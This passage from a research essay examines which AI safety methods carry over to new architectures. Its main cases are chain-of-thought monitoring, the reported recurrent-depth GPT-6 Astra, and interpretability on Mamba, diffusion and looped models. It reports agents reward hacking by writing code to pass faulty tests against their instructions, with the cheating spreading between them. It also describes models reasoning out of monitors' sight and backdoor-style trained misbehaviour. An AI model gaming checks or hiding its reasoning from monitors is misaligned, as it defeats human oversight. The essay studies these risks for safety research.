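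In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) studied whether AI agents pick up cheating from one another, a question the 2016 list did not cover. Across 17 experiments, 20,111 agents each had to solve a programming problem that came with a faulty test, which correct code would fail. An agent could act honestly by submitting correct code anyway or reporting the fault, or it could cheat by writing code to pass the faulty test, which its instructions forbade.

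In the first experiment, 7% of agents cheated when working alone. In teams that shared a record of their work, 94% of agents cheated after seeing a teammate's cheat marked as accepted, compared with 4% of those who saw only honest work. Catching the cheat did not fully stop it from spreading. An AI reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheats, yet 59 of the 172 agents who then saw them also cheated. In networks of 256 agents, 44% of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the others. Claude Opus 5.5 was an exception. It reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat.

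Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments, and every task was a programming problem with one faulty test, so the figures do not show how often this happens in ordinary use. The models were also not in training. They were gaming an automatic check, and the information in front of them changed their behaviour. The 2016 definition in "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" still fits, but the paper mostly looks for remedies in the design of one agent's reward, which would not address a shared record that makes cheating look acceptable. Its proposal to plant weaknesses as "trip wires" and see whether an agent would exploit them has aged better, and Vaid's faulty tests work in much the same way.

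The table compares the main parts of the earlier agenda.

| Work | What it assumed about the system | What became of it | Position in 2025–26 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five concrete problems (2016) | A learning system with an explicit objective | The definitions outlasted the robot examples | Side effects and reward hacking are active subjects again |
| Cooperative inverse reinforcement learning (2016) | Listed states and actions, and a known set of possible goals | Exact solutions stayed limited to small problems | RLHF keeps a simplified version of the idea |
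| RLHF (2017) | Outputs that a person can compare | Became standard for language models | In wide use, with known weaknesses |
| Gridworlds (2017) | Listed states, simple moves, and visible and hidden scores | Became a benchmark for safe reinforcement learning | Researchers run text versions on language models |
| Side-effect penalties (2018) | A defined state, a neutral baseline and a way to calculate reachability | Found little use in language models | Permissions and reversibility rules address the same problem |
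| Debate (2018) | Statements that a person can judge | Researchers revised the theory for pretrained models | Active research, not yet an established safeguard |
| Circuits in image models (by 2020) | Access to the weights, and parts with recognisable meanings | Moved to transformers with new tools | One of the largest areas of safety research |

### Survivors and their supporters

Seven examples are too few to establish a rule and, like the earlier histories of AI, they leave out ideas that disappeared. The move to language models was also a smaller change than some that could come, since researchers kept using neural networks and gradient descent.

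A method may also have survived because of who supported it. Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei co-wrote the papers on RLHF and debate, and both worked at OpenAI as it turned to language models. But Miljan Martic and Shane Legg of DeepMind co-wrote the papers on gridworlds, RLHF and side-effect penalties, so the penalties had well-placed supporters too. These careers are some evidence against strong lock-in, because the same people worked on several approaches and dropped some of them. But like LeCun and Silver, they could change subject more safely than most researchers.

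RLHF also had a commercial advantage because it gave companies the instruction-following chatbots they needed. A safety technique that did not improve a product might have spread much more slowly, no matter how easily it transferred to language models.

The methods that faded may still work elsewhere. *A Review of Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2022) lists the gridworlds among the benchmarks for safe reinforcement learning, a separate field that works on robots and other control problems. A warehouse robot has a fairly well-defined state, so a side-effect penalty might still suit it. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety, Revisited* (2024) compares three of the 2016 problems with real cases and looks for aspects of the harm that the original definitions miss, so even the definitions may need more work.

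Wide use is weak evidence that a method makes AI systems safe. RLHF is valuable when people can tell whether an answer is good. When they can't, it may reward a model for convincing them, and its wide use would then have spread that problem to every system trained with it.

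## What happens to a safety method when the architecture changes

Chain-of-thought monitoring is a closer test of overfitting than the methods designed for game-playing agents. In 2025 its leading supporters published a list of changes that could ruin it. About a year later, one of those changes, a new architecture, reportedly appeared in a model from a company that relied heavily on the method.

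The monitor that reads the chain of thought is usually another language model. If it flags something suspicious, the developer can block the action or look more closely.

### Why a transformer has to write things down

A transformer writes text in tokens, which are words or parts of words. To choose each token, it passes lists of numbers through its layers in order. Attention lets a layer use what lower layers computed at earlier tokens, but not what higher layers computed. If layer 80 works out something useful at one token, layer 20 cannot use it at the next unless the model writes the result as a token, which then becomes part of the input to layer 1.

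The number of layers in a model limits how many steps it can do in sequence before it writes a word. If each layer does one step, a model with 100 layers can do about 100 steps between words.

Suppose a task is like a treasure hunt with 1,000 clues, each giving the location of the next. A 100-layer model that follows one clue per layer has to write down its progress at least nine times. Larger layers would not help, because the model can't look for clue 500 until it has found clue 499. By contrast, the model could add up 1,000 numbers in ten rounds by adding them in pairs, then adding the sums in pairs, and so on.

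In general, if a task needs S steps in sequence and the model can do D steps without writing, the smallest number of intermediate notes is

⌈S/D⌉ − 1,

where the brackets mean rounding up to a whole number.

*Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025) describes the "externalised reasoning property". On sufficiently hard tasks, a transformer has to use its chain of thought as working memory, and people can normally understand what it writes. The architecture creates the need to write, but the text is readable because pretraining taught the model to use words roughly as people do. If developers score only the final answer during reinforcement learning, training also gives the model no direct reason to make its reasoning look innocent. Monitoring the chain of thought therefore depends on the architecture, the pretraining data and the way developers use reinforcement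 learning, and a change in any of these could weaken it.

Korbak and colleagues also distinguished reasoning that a model has to write out from reasoning that it only tends to write out. A monitor can use both, but the tendency can fade during ordinary training. The need remains as long as the model can do only a limited number of reasoning steps without writing them out.

### The warning and the reliance

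The paper, whose 41 authors included researchers at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, called the method a "new and fragile opportunity" in its subtitle. It warned that more reinforcement learning might make the written reasoning drift away from ordinary English. Developers might grade the reasoning itself, or put pressure on it indirectly by rewarding attractive final answers. They might also adopt architectures that can do long reasoning in internal numerical states. The paper said such models "might not need to verbalize any of their thoughts".

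Tomek Korbak, one of the paper's two lead authors, repeated the warning after moving to OpenAI. In a November 2025 talk, *Chain of Thought Monitorability for AI Safety*, he said that researchers had been lucky that models reason in natural language, and he again listed a shift to internal reasoning among the threats (Korbak, 2025).

Meanwhile, chain-of-thought monitoring was working. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* reported that monitors with access to a model's reasoning could be far more effective than those with access to only its actions and answers. The conference version, *Monitoring Monitorability*, found that longer chains of thought were usually easier to monitor. In March 2026 OpenAI still described its models' reasoning as "generally interpretable and easy to monitor". A month later, Guan, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Open Sourcing Monitorability Evaluations*,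 called the method an important part of the company's safety strategy.

OpenAI had also made product decisions to protect chain-of-thought monitoring. In *An Alien Mind*, OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), wrote that the company hid the chain of thought of its first reasoning model, o1-preview, from users mainly so that nobody would feel pressure to train the reasoning to look presentable. The company accepted a less open product to keep the reasoning useful for monitoring.

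### Recurrent depth and opaque serial depth

Recurrent depth raises the number of steps a model can take without writing anything down. If a 100-layer model runs all its layers four times before choosing each token, it can take about 400 steps per token. The treasure hunt then needs two intermediate notes instead of nine.

A developer can also loop only some of the layers. If k of a model's L layers run n times and the rest run once, the number of steps is

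D = L + k(n − 1).

If a 100-layer model runs 30 of its layers four times and the rest once, it takes 190 steps. The loops reuse the same weights, so the model gets deeper without getting larger. Fortune (2026) reported that the technique can make models considerably cheaper to run, which matters when business customers are complaining about prices. Looping also uses the same kinds of calculation as an ordinary transformer, so companies could adopt it without waiting for new chips.

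A model's opaque serial depth is the longest run of sequential computation it can do without passing through readable text. Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah of Google DeepMind defined this measure in 2026, and Redwood Research then worked out a version that companies could calculate and publish. The table uses the simple count of one step per layer.

| Design | Steps between written words |
|---|---|
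| 100 layers, each run once | 100 |
| 50 layers, each run twice | 100 |
| 100 layers, 30 of them run four times | 190 |
| 100 layers, each run four times | 400 |
| 100 layers, with 1,000 rounds of latent reasoning | 100,000 |

In latent reasoning, a model feeds its internal numbers, instead of a written word, back to the first layer, and can repeat this many times. This is much closer to the "neuralese" people fear, which is reasoning that humans cannot read. Loops alone do not make a model unusually deep, as the first two rows show. A 50-layer model that runs twice per word goes through 100 layers before writing each word, the same as a 100-layer model that runs once.

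Counting layers is imprecise, because designers can put very different amounts of computation into one layer. Redwood Research instead counts elementary operations that each turn two numbers into one. For a standard transformer this gives roughly

depth = L × (4⌈log₂ h⌉ + ⌈log₂ n⌉ + 17),

where h is the length of the list of numbers the model keeps for each token and n is the number of tokens in the text. With 100 layers, h = 8,192 and n = 131,072, the bracket is 52 + 17 + 17 = 86, and the depth is 8,600. Doubling the length of the text adds only about 1%, whereas running every layer twice doubles the depth.

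No open-source model that reasons in text has a depth above 17,000 by this measure, and the depth of such models has hardly increased in recent years. Developers got longer reasoning by letting models write more. Redwood Research estimates that even doubling depth through loops would equal years of ordinary growth in depth.

Depth is only a proxy for what a model can do without writing text. DeepSeek-V4-Pro, an open-source model, counts as unusually deep because it runs long sequences of very small calculations, which Redwood Research considers a flaw in the definition of depth. A deep model might also use its depth poorly. The measure is still useful because a developer can calculate it before training begins, when the design is easier to change.

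### GPT-6 Astra

On 1 September 2026, The Information reported, citing an anonymous source, that OpenAI had used recurrent depth in its new model, GPT-6 Astra. Ryan Greenblatt said that, if true, this "may be the single worst development for AI security/safety to date" (Hashim, 2026, *What's neuralese and why is everyone so concerned about it?*). Jakub Pachocki replied that OpenAI cared deeply about chain-of-thought monitoring and that the depth of Astra's computation was "within a factor of two of GPT-4". He did not deny that the model used recurrence.

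If GPT-4 could do 100 steps between written words, an illustrative figure, Astra could do at most 200. It would still have to write at least four notes on the treasure hunt, so it would be far from doing all its reasoning unseen. But GPT-4 dates from 2023, and Pachocki's comparison did not show how much deeper Astra was than GPT-5.6 Sol, the model it replaced. A doubling is also large by the standards of recent transformers. His answer was good evidence against the most alarming reading of the report, but only weak evidence that the change was harmless.

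OpenAI released Astra on 3 September. In OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), the company listed a fall in monitorability among the most important facts about the launch. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) gave the details. In the main tests, Astra did a task and a second model answered a question about what it had done, such as whether a hint had influenced its answer. The score combines the share of real cases that the monitor caught with the share of innocent cases that it correctly cleared:

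score = (share caught) × (share cleared).

A monitor that catches 90% and clears 80% scores 0.72. One that flags everything scores zero.

Monitors that read only the chain of thought scored lower on Astra than on Sol for most lengths of reasoning. Most of the gap arose because Astra wrote shorter chains of thought and more often wrote nothing or almost nothing. The gap mostly closed when Astra wrote at length, but it remained in two of the tests, so a reduced need to write cannot fully explain it. Monitors given only Astra's actions did better than they had on Sol, although OpenAI found that some of this improvement came from faults in the tests.

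The UK AI Security Institute measured how well Astra could solve mathematics problems without writing out any reasoning. It reported the result as a time horizon, which measures the difficulty of the problems a model can solve by how long they would take a person. Astra's time horizon was 30.9 minutes, compared with 3.6 minutes for Sol. Some of the problems may have been in Astra's training data, which would inflate its result. The institute also found that people could generally still understand the reasoning Astra did write, though it was more compressed than Sol's.

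Three days after the launch, Pachocki called chain-of-thought monitoring OpenAI's "primary bet" for checking how its training methods generalise, and wrote that the company's ability to rely on it was "progressively diminishing". He gave several reasons, but architecture was not among them. Models now mix their reasoning with messages to people and other AI systems, and developers have to supervise many of those messages. Models are also getting better at controlling their own reasoning, and better pretraining has made them more capable without any written reasoning.

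### How much of the fall came from the architecture

A model can need fewer notes because a change of architecture has raised D, the number of steps it can do without writing. It can also need fewer because better training has lowered S, the number of steps the task takes, if the model has learned a shortcut or memorized a result that it once had to work out. In the treasure hunt, four loops cut the minimum from nine notes to two. Halving the number of steps without changing the architecture cuts it from nine to four, and doing both cuts it to one. A monitor would see only that there were fewer notes, so the short chains of thought in Astra's tests fit either explanation.

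OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (10 November 2026) examined four possible causes: pretraining, architecture, reinforcement learning and training on data generated by other models. As proxies for monitorability, it used how capable a model is without a chain of thought and how well it can control what its chain of thought contains. Higher scores on either suggest that the model will be harder to monitor.

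The study judged pretraining by perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text. If pᵢ is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next, then over N tokens

perplexity = exp(−(1/N) Σ ln pᵢ).

Perplexity measures how well a model predicts the next token, and lower is better. A model that always gave the right token a probability of one in eight would have a perplexity of 8. OpenAI found that lower perplexity and some architecture changes improved models' ability to reason without a chain of thought, while reinforcement learning and model-generated data could increase their control over what the chain of thought contains. It called these two abilities imperfect proxies for how hard a model is to monitor, but concluded that models will become harder to monitor as developers scale them up.

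Pretraining has always aimed to improve perplexity. If better perplexity alone reduces how much models need to write, chain-of-thought monitoring would have lost some of its value even if every company had kept the ordinary transformer. *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability* (draganover, 2026) provides independent evidence of this effect, collecting results that show models with lower perplexity consistently do more without written reasoning. draganover adds that architectural changes, such as Astra's reported loops, can increase this ability further.

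The dispute is over how large that further increase is. Gizmodo reported that Korbak attributed Astra's fall in monitorability to greater intelligence and not to "architecture changes". OpenAI wrote in the system card that it was "quite confident" architecture had not caused the change in Astra's control over its chain of thought. That statement concerns only control, and the loops would probably matter more for the other proxy, capability without written reasoning. Redwood Research called the cause of the fall unclear and thought the public evidence was consistent with greater depth contributing significantly. OpenAI has an interest in defending its design, and Redwood Research employs Greenblatt, who had already condemned that design.

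One way to separate the causes is to check whether Astra does better without written reasoning than its perplexity would predict. The answer depends on which models are used to fit the trend line behind that prediction. Including Astra pulls the line towards it and makes it look less unusual. Barlark's *Perplexity Goes Down, Model Goes Quiet* (2026), an AI-written summary of draganover's post, says that OpenAI's trend line included Astra. On one benchmark, Astra was about 6.6 standard deviations above a line fitted only to earlier models, where a standard deviation is a model's typical distance from the line.

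If the figure is right, something besides better prediction of text probably changed. That may have been the loops, but Astra also had new training data and new reinforcement learning, and its results without written reasoning may be inflated. A clean test would compare two models with the same training data and perplexity, only one of which uses loops. Until OpenAI publishes such a comparison for Astra, the most defensible view is that rising capability would have weakened the method anyway and that the architecture may have made this happen sooner.

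### Overfitting with open eyes

*Astra appears to think without showing its work* (Constantin, 2026) pointed out that Greenblatt and Pachocki, who were on opposite sides of the September dispute, had both co-written the 2025 warning. The people who knew most about the method had named new architectures as a threat to it. Even so, they relied on it because it caught misbehaviour that other methods missed.

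Their choice also looks reasonable under the earlier formula for a technique's expected value. Suppose monitoring is worth 10 under the old conditions and half that after they change, and the chance of a change is 50%. Its expected value is 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 5 = 7.5. A method that works equally well on any architecture would have to be worth more than 7.5 to be the better choice, and no such method was available in 2025. Korbak and colleagues thought that interpretability still needed research breakthroughs before it could reliably oversee language-model agents.

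The formula doesn't account for who controls the chance of a change. Kuhn's astronomers had no say in whether someone would propose a better theory of the planets, but OpenAI chose Astra's architecture, so it controlled part of the risk to the method it depended on. Its safety researchers could have known exactly what would weaken their monitors and still been unable to prevent it, if the savings from the new design mattered more to the company.

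Career lock-in explains little of this. The method was only a few years old, and its supporters publicised its weaknesses. The failure to prepare a replacement was more serious. Korbak and colleagues had recommended monitoring as an addition to other safety methods, but OpenAI relied on it as its main way of checking its models. It was already becoming less effective in September 2026, when OpenAI wrote that it was still investigating alternatives, such as monitors that read a network's internal numbers directly. OpenAI also said that it would not accept a further decline beyond some limit unless it had new ways to show that alignment generalises, but it did not specify the limit.

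Some of the loss may be reversible. Bakker and Anwar (2026), in *Monitorability Is Trainable*, describe an extra stage of training that rewards a model when its chain of thought carries information about its output. The reward is based on mutual information,

I(C; Y) = H(Y) − H(Y | C),

where H(Y) is the uncertainty about the output Y and H(Y | C) is what remains after reading the chain of thought C. If four answers are equally likely, the uncertainty is two bits. If the chain of thought narrows them to two, one bit remains, so it has supplied one bit of information. The training needs no monitor, which avoids teaching the model to satisfy a particular one. It improved monitorability in all three models whose chains of thought the researchers had deliberately made less informative.

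Changes in training had made those three models harder to monitor. The remedy can make a model write more than it needs to, which would help with Astra's short chains of thought if a weaker tendency to write caused them. It cannot restore the need to write, because that depends on how much the model can compute between written words.

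## Which safety methods carry over to other architectures

Chain-of-thought monitoring is vulnerable to a change of architecture because it needs a model that has to write out its reasoning. Most other safety methods rely on properties that more architectures share. The table sorts them by what they require of a system, from least to most demanding. Activations are the numbers a network computes as it processes an input.

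| What the method requires | Examples | Prospects on a new architecture |
|---|---|---|
| Outputs | Tests for dangerous abilities, jailbreaking attempts, much control work | Should run almost unchanged |
| The ability to train the system | RLHF, training in a flaw in order to study it | Researchers can repeat it, but the effects may differ |
| Access to activations | Probes, steering, sparse autoencoders | Researchers have to refit it and sometimes redesign it |
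| One specific layout | Tracing attention, chain-of-thought monitoring | May have nothing to work on |

A safety project can also carry over in part. Suppose researchers train a language model to give wrong answers whenever a question mentions Bob. They then fit a probe, a simple formula that reads the model's activations, and find that it can still recover the right answers. The probe is useless on a model with a new architecture, because it was fitted to the old model's activations. The experimental design carries over, because anyone who can train the new model can train it to behave the same way. Researchers would have to rerun the experiment to find out whether the new model can also represent the right answer while giving a wrong one.

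### Tests and training

Researchers could probably repeat most of their language model safety work on very different systems. Black-box evaluations require only a system's outputs, and much control work depends only on the AI being a program running on a computer.

Training experiments require a little more of a new system. Researchers could train it to misbehave in one narrow setting and check whether it misbehaves elsewhere, or try to make it believe false facts. If it goes through pretraining, they could test whether documents about reward hacking make it more likely to cheat, as they can with language models. On this view, a good research question is still useful after the model that prompted it has been replaced, and AI coding assistants could do much of the work of rerunning the experiment. RLHF is an encouraging precedent because its central idea stayed the same when researchers moved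 it from video games to language models.

A safety method can run on another architecture but work less well there. Most language models write from left to right, predicting each word from the ones before it. A diffusion language model starts with a passage of masked words, predicts them all, keeps some of the predictions and repeats until the text is complete.

*When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment* (2026) gives a theoretical reason to think that safety training exploits left-to-right writing. A model that has begun to refuse tends to continue, so training may change little more than the opening words of its answers. A diffusion model can fill in the end of an answer before the beginning, so this shortcut may not work for it. *A2D* (2025) describes safety training for diffusion models as largely unexplored and presents a method that keeps the aim of safety training but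 changes the procedure to suit text written in any order.

### Interpretability on recurrent models

Methods that look inside a network should be harder to move. Researchers got a chance to check in 2024, when recurrent language models had caught up with transformers of the same size. A transformer can look back at every earlier word. A recurrent model such as Mamba or RWKV keeps a running summary of fixed size, its state, and updates it at each word. In simplified form,

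hₜ = Aₜhₜ₋₁ + Bₜxₜ,

where hₜ is the new state, xₜ is the new input, Aₜ sets how much of the old state to keep and Bₜ sets how much of the input to add. Mamba adjusts both according to what it is reading, and has no attention at all.

In *Does Transformer Interpretability Transfer to RNNs?*, Paulo, Marshall and Belrose (2024) repeated an experiment that Belrose and Alex Mallen had designed for transformers. They used Mamba and a transformer of similar size pretrained on the same text. On eleven tasks, they trained the models to answer correctly when the prompt mentioned Alice and wrongly when it mentioned Bob. They fitted probes on easy questions with Alice and tested them on hard questions with Bob, because people may one day need to check answers they cannot verify themselves.

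A score of 1 means that a probe always ranks true answers above false ones, and 0.5 is no better than guessing. One simple probe, based on the difference between average activations, scored 0.78 on Mamba and 0.75 on the transformer. On two of the arithmetic tasks, it was close to guessing on both models. A detector for unusual activations did slightly worse on Mamba, scoring 0.82 compared with 0.85. The design therefore transferred easily and worked about as well on Mamba as on the transformer, although Mamba needed its own probes.

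Paulo and colleagues also tried steering, which pushes a model towards a behaviour by changing its activations. They averaged the activations on examples that showed the behaviour, subtracted the average on examples that did not, and added a multiple of the difference while the model ran. This changed the probability of a behaviour by at most 15 percentage points in Mamba and 20 in the transformer, and hardly affected flattery or refusal in either. They had expected recurrent models to be easier to steer because researchers can also change their state, but doing so helped only a little.

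#### Finding where a model keeps a fact

Those methods treat activations as a block of numbers, without asking which part of the network does what. Sharma, Atkinson and Bau (2024), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in Mamba*, tried something closer to the machinery. They gave Mamba the words "Michael Jordan professionally played", which it completes with "basketball", and saved its activations. Then they replaced Jordan with Pelé, which changes the answer to "soccer", and restored the saved activations one place at a time to see which of them brought basketball back. The effect of restoring one place is

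(p_restored − p_changed) / (p_original − p_changed),

where each p is the probability of "basketball" in that run. If it falls from 0.9 to 0.1 when the name changes and returns to 0.5 after the repair, the effect is 0.4/0.8, or one half.

Across 400 facts, the largest effects came in the early and middle layers at the last word of the person's name, and in the later layers at the end of the prompt. Transformers show the same pattern. Sharma and colleagues could also insert a false fact into Mamba by slightly changing one set of weights, as Bau and other colleagues had done with transformers. But one type of transformer component matters mainly at the name, and no part of Mamba specialises so cleanly.

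Another method carried over only partly. In a transformer, researchers can block the attention between two particular words to see whether information passes between them. Mamba blends each word into its state, so Sharma and colleagues could not block the connection between just two words, only a word's influence on all later words at once. This less precise test suggested that facts flow through Mamba much as they do through transformers, but it could not isolate what happens at the final word.

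They speculated that the similarity comes from the task. A model that reads from left to right can identify the person a sentence is about only once the name is complete, so that is a natural point to look up facts about them. If they are right, the finding should hold for future left-to-right models whatever their architecture, but might fail for diffusion models.

More than two years later, the survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) still concluded that many interpretability techniques do not directly apply to Mamba and RWKV. It listed basic open questions, such as how these models store information in their states and how to trace causes from one update to the next. Paulo and colleagues had not tested any circuit-tracing tools. The shift to a new architecture may also be gradual, because developers can add new kinds of layers to a transformer long before they remove the old ones.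 Tools built for the old layers would then explain a shrinking part of the model.

### Sparse autoencoders

A single neuron often responds to several unrelated things, so reading neurons one by one explains little. A sparse autoencoder is a small extra network that splits activations into features that people can read separately. It rewrites a list of activations x as

x̂ = f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + f₃d₃ + …,

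where each d is a direction that the autoencoder has learned and each f, which is never negative, measures how strongly that feature is present. Training minimises

‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σ fᵢ.

In a sparse autoencoder's loss, the squared error keeps the reconstruction x̂ close to the original activations, and the penalty λΣfᵢ keeps most features switched off. People or another model then try to name each feature from the passages that switch it on. The loss doesn't refer to attention, so researchers can fit a sparse autoencoder to any network with activations.

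Wang, Ge and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Universality*, used autoencoders to compare Mamba with Pythia, a transformer trained on the same text. The autoencoders split the 768 activation values at each layer into 24,576 features. For every Pythia feature, the researchers looked for the Mamba feature that rose and fell with it most closely over a million tokens. They also measured how well Pythia's features matched those of more closely related models.

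| What they compared with Pythia's features | Average best correlation |
|---|---|
| Mamba | 0.74 |
| Another Pythia, trained from a different random start | 0.76 |
| The same Pythia, with newly trained autoencoders | 0.81 |

Changing the architecture therefore weakened the match between features hardly more than retraining the same architecture did. Individual neurons showed almost no match between the two models, so the result depended on comparing features instead. The closest matches were mostly simple features, such as one for a punctuation mark or a word ending. More complex features, which are probably nearer to what a safety researcher would look for, usually had correlations between 0.3 and 0.8. They also matched less well between two Pythia models, so the difference in architecture doesn't explain all of the weaker matching.

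Wang and colleagues also traced how Mamba continues a pattern. If a text contains A followed by B, and A then appears again, a language model tends to predict B. A transformer does this mainly with two attention heads, components that select which earlier words to use. Mamba stores A and B together in its state, one word late for unknown reasons, and retrieves B later. The algorithm is the same, but researchers could not have used its location in a transformer to find it in Mamba.

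*Comparing Latent Concept Formation in State Space Models and Transformers* (Nagaraj, 2026) found no systematic difference between a small Mamba and an even smaller Pythia. On its measure, 99.98% of Mamba's features lay towards the top of the similarity scale. Wang and colleagues had found a wide spread, so this near-complete agreement may be partly due to the measure.

Matching features are useful only if they mean something. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (2026) surveys research that includes a paper reporting that automatic interpretability scores do not distinguish trained transformers from random ones. A tool could therefore pass its usual checks on a new architecture yet reveal nothing about what the network has learned.

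### Diffusion, loops and hidden reasoning

Sparse autoencoders needed some redesign for diffusion models. In *DLM-Scope*, Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) had to decide whether the autoencoders should learn from masked or visible words, and how to steer a model that revises its text many times. They pushed the same feature at every revision, then scored how much more of the intended concept appeared in the text, adjusting for fluency.

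Steering worked better on the diffusion model Dream-7B than on an ordinary transformer at five of the six layers tested. Dream's best score, 0.38, came at the deepest layer, where the transformer scored −0.02. At the remaining layer the transformer scored higher, 0.14 to 0.11. The comparison favours Dream, because researchers could intervene at each of 30 steps. Replacing a transformer's activations with an autoencoder's reconstruction of them normally makes its predictions worse, but doing the same in Dream's early layers could make its predictions better.

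#### Looped transformers

The results for looped models are most relevant to GPT-6 Astra, which reportedly repeats some of its layers. Blayney, Arroyo and colleagues (2026) studied four much smaller looped models in *A Mechanistic Analysis of Looped Reasoning Language Models*. In three of them, the activations settled as the loops continued, until each layer produced nearly the same result on every pass.

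Ordinary transformers work in stages, first mixing information between words and later refining the choice of the next word. Most of the looped models repeated similar stages in every loop, so a researcher who knows what the middle layers of a transformer do would have a fair idea of what to expect from them. The exception was Huginn, whose stages were unlike those of any known ordinary model. Blayney and colleagues attribute this to the way Huginn rescales its activations at every layer.

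A standard tool, the logit lens, had already given inconsistent results on Huginn. The lens translates a layer's activations into the words that the model would favour if it stopped there. *Latent Chain-of-Thought?* (Lu, Yang and colleagues, 2025) applied it to Huginn while the model did simple arithmetic, running its four looped layers 16 times. At the fourth looped layer, the lens produced words such as "unity" and "friendships", while decoding the same activations with the model's own final layers produced digits. At the first looped layer, the lens produced digits and the other method did not.

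Someone using only the usual lens might have concluded that the fourth layer contained nothing of interest. Lu and colleagues also looked for hidden step-by-step reasoning, in which an intermediate result should appear before the final answer, but the two appeared at about the same time. Huginn got only 19% of the arithmetic problems right, so a more capable looped model might well reason differently.

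#### Models that reason without words

Other models reason in steps that never become text. In *Are Latent Reasoning Models Easily Interpretable?*, Dilgren and Wiegreffe (2026) studied two methods of training such models, each allowing six hidden steps. One problem asked how long Carmen spent on three crosswords at 10 minutes each and eight sudokus at 5 minutes each. They translated the hidden steps into likely words and could find 30, then 40, then the answer, 70.

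Researchers found a complete, correct working for 65% to 93% of the arithmetic problems that the models answered correctly, depending on the model. On logic puzzles, the models gave almost the same answers without any hidden steps, so the steps explained little about those answers.

These results are better than fears about neuralese would suggest, but the models were trained by replacing written solutions with hidden steps, which favored keeping the steps in the same order. A model that developed its own way of reasoning might be harder to follow. Dilgren and Wiegreffe also tried to recover the reasoning without knowing the correct steps in advance, and succeeded for most correct answers but only a minority of wrong ones. A safety monitor would therefore be less reliable on wrong answers, where it is most needed, although a failure to find readable reasoning could itself be a warning.

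*Observable Patterns Are Not Explanations* (2026) adds that a pattern in the hidden steps may have no influence on the answer. It recommends changing the supposed cause and checking whether the behaviour changes too, but acknowledges that even the results of such tests can fit several explanations.

#### World models

World models, which LeCun's start-up is developing, may not use words internally. According to *Delta-JEPA* (2026), a model that plans needs to predict how different actions lead to different futures, but it doesn't need to produce photorealistic pictures of them. One family of world models therefore predicts only in an internal code. V-JEPA 2 learned this way from more than a million hours of video. *Probing the Latent World* (2026) points out that V-JEPA 2 is hard to interpret because it was deliberately built without a part that turns its predictions back into images. Researchers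 can still fit probes, but they have no equivalent of the logit lens to start from.

Developers could make such models easier to read from the outset. *LpWM* (2026) describes a world model trained to use sparse codes, in which most of the numbers are zero. The positions of the nonzero numbers indicated the kind of situation, and their sizes indicated the details. The sparse version also succeeded more often than a comparable dense one on a harder planning task.

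### Do different networks learn similar representations?

Much of the hope for moving interpretability tools to other architectures rests on the Platonic Representation Hypothesis. Minyoung Huh and colleagues proposed in 2024 that as models improve, their internal representations become more alike, even if the models differ in architecture or one learns from text and the other from images. They suggested that this happens because the models are all modelling the same world. If this is right, researchers might translate an unfamiliar model's activations into those of a model they already understand.

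Measuring the similarity of two networks is difficult because they arrange their activations differently. Researchers usually give both networks the same inputs and compare how each relates those inputs to one another. For example, they can count how many of the k inputs closest to a given input are the same in both networks. *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) calls the evidence for convergence "already overwhelming", but notes that nobody agrees on what the models are converging towards.

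*Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) found that some of the apparent convergence comes from the size of the networks. For several common measures, unrelated networks look more alike as the number of activations grows relative to the number of inputs. Researchers also tend to compare every layer of one model with every layer of the other and report the best match. Deeper models have more pairs of layers to compare, which makes a close match by chance more likely.

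To correct for both, they shuffled the inputs so that any remaining similarity was due to chance, and counted only similarity above that level. Chance has less effect on counts of shared neighbours. With n inputs, unrelated networks of any size share an average of k/(n − 1) of each input's k nearest neighbours, or about 1% for 10 neighbours among 1,000 inputs.

After the correction, the networks still placed the same inputs close together, but the distances between those neighbours differed, and the convergence in overall arrangement largely disappeared. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) takes this as a sign that part of the original result may have been spurious correlation. Shi, Han and colleagues (2026) replied in *From Plato to Aristotle* that correcting for the selection of the best-matching layers can itself remove a real trend, so whether the networks converge overall remains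 open.

Other evidence suggests that models converge more in how they take in information than in how they use it. *Convergence Without Understanding* (2026) compared language models with 1.5 billion to 72 billion weights. Their similarity was concentrated in the layers before a model settles on an answer, and was greatest on problems where reasoning failed. Untrained models were more alike than trained ones, scoring 0.864 compared with 0.612, so some of the similarity must come from a shared architecture. The evidence of convergence is weakest for an AI system's goals and plans, which probably determine its most worrying behaviour.

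#### Translating a tool from one model to another

A more practical test is to move a tool and see whether it works. Researchers run two models, A and B, on the same text and fit a matrix M that predicts B's activations from A's. A steering vector is a push in some direction, so they multiply it by M. A probe needs different treatment, as *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (2026) explains. It gives A's activations a score w·h_A, so to use it on B, researchers need a second matrix N that predicts A's activations from B's. The score, apart from a constant, becomes

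w·(N h_B) = (Nᵀw)·h_B,

which makes Nᵀw the new probe. This can work only if the two models represent the concept in ways that the matrices can match.

*Transferring Linear Features Across Language Models With Model Stitching* (2025) reports that steering vectors for changing the language of a model's answers, when transferred from a smaller Gemma model to a larger one, had almost full effect for some languages and almost none for others. Both models were transformers from the same family. Transferring a tool to a new architecture would be more valuable and is probably harder.

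### If the next systems learn differently

Even if researchers can repeat every experiment on a new kind of system, the results may be less informative. A personality test that identifies sycophantic language models might not predict anything about the new system. A flaw that researchers deliberately train into the system might differ from the flaws it would develop on its own. If the system were better at recognising tests, all the behavioural evidence would be harder to interpret. The hypothesis that different models learn similar representations offers some reassurance, but models that represent a question similarly can still reason about it differently.

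Work on language models could also help indirectly, because trustworthy models could help build and monitor their successors. To do this, they would need to perform as well as they can on problems whose results are hard to check, and report their failures.

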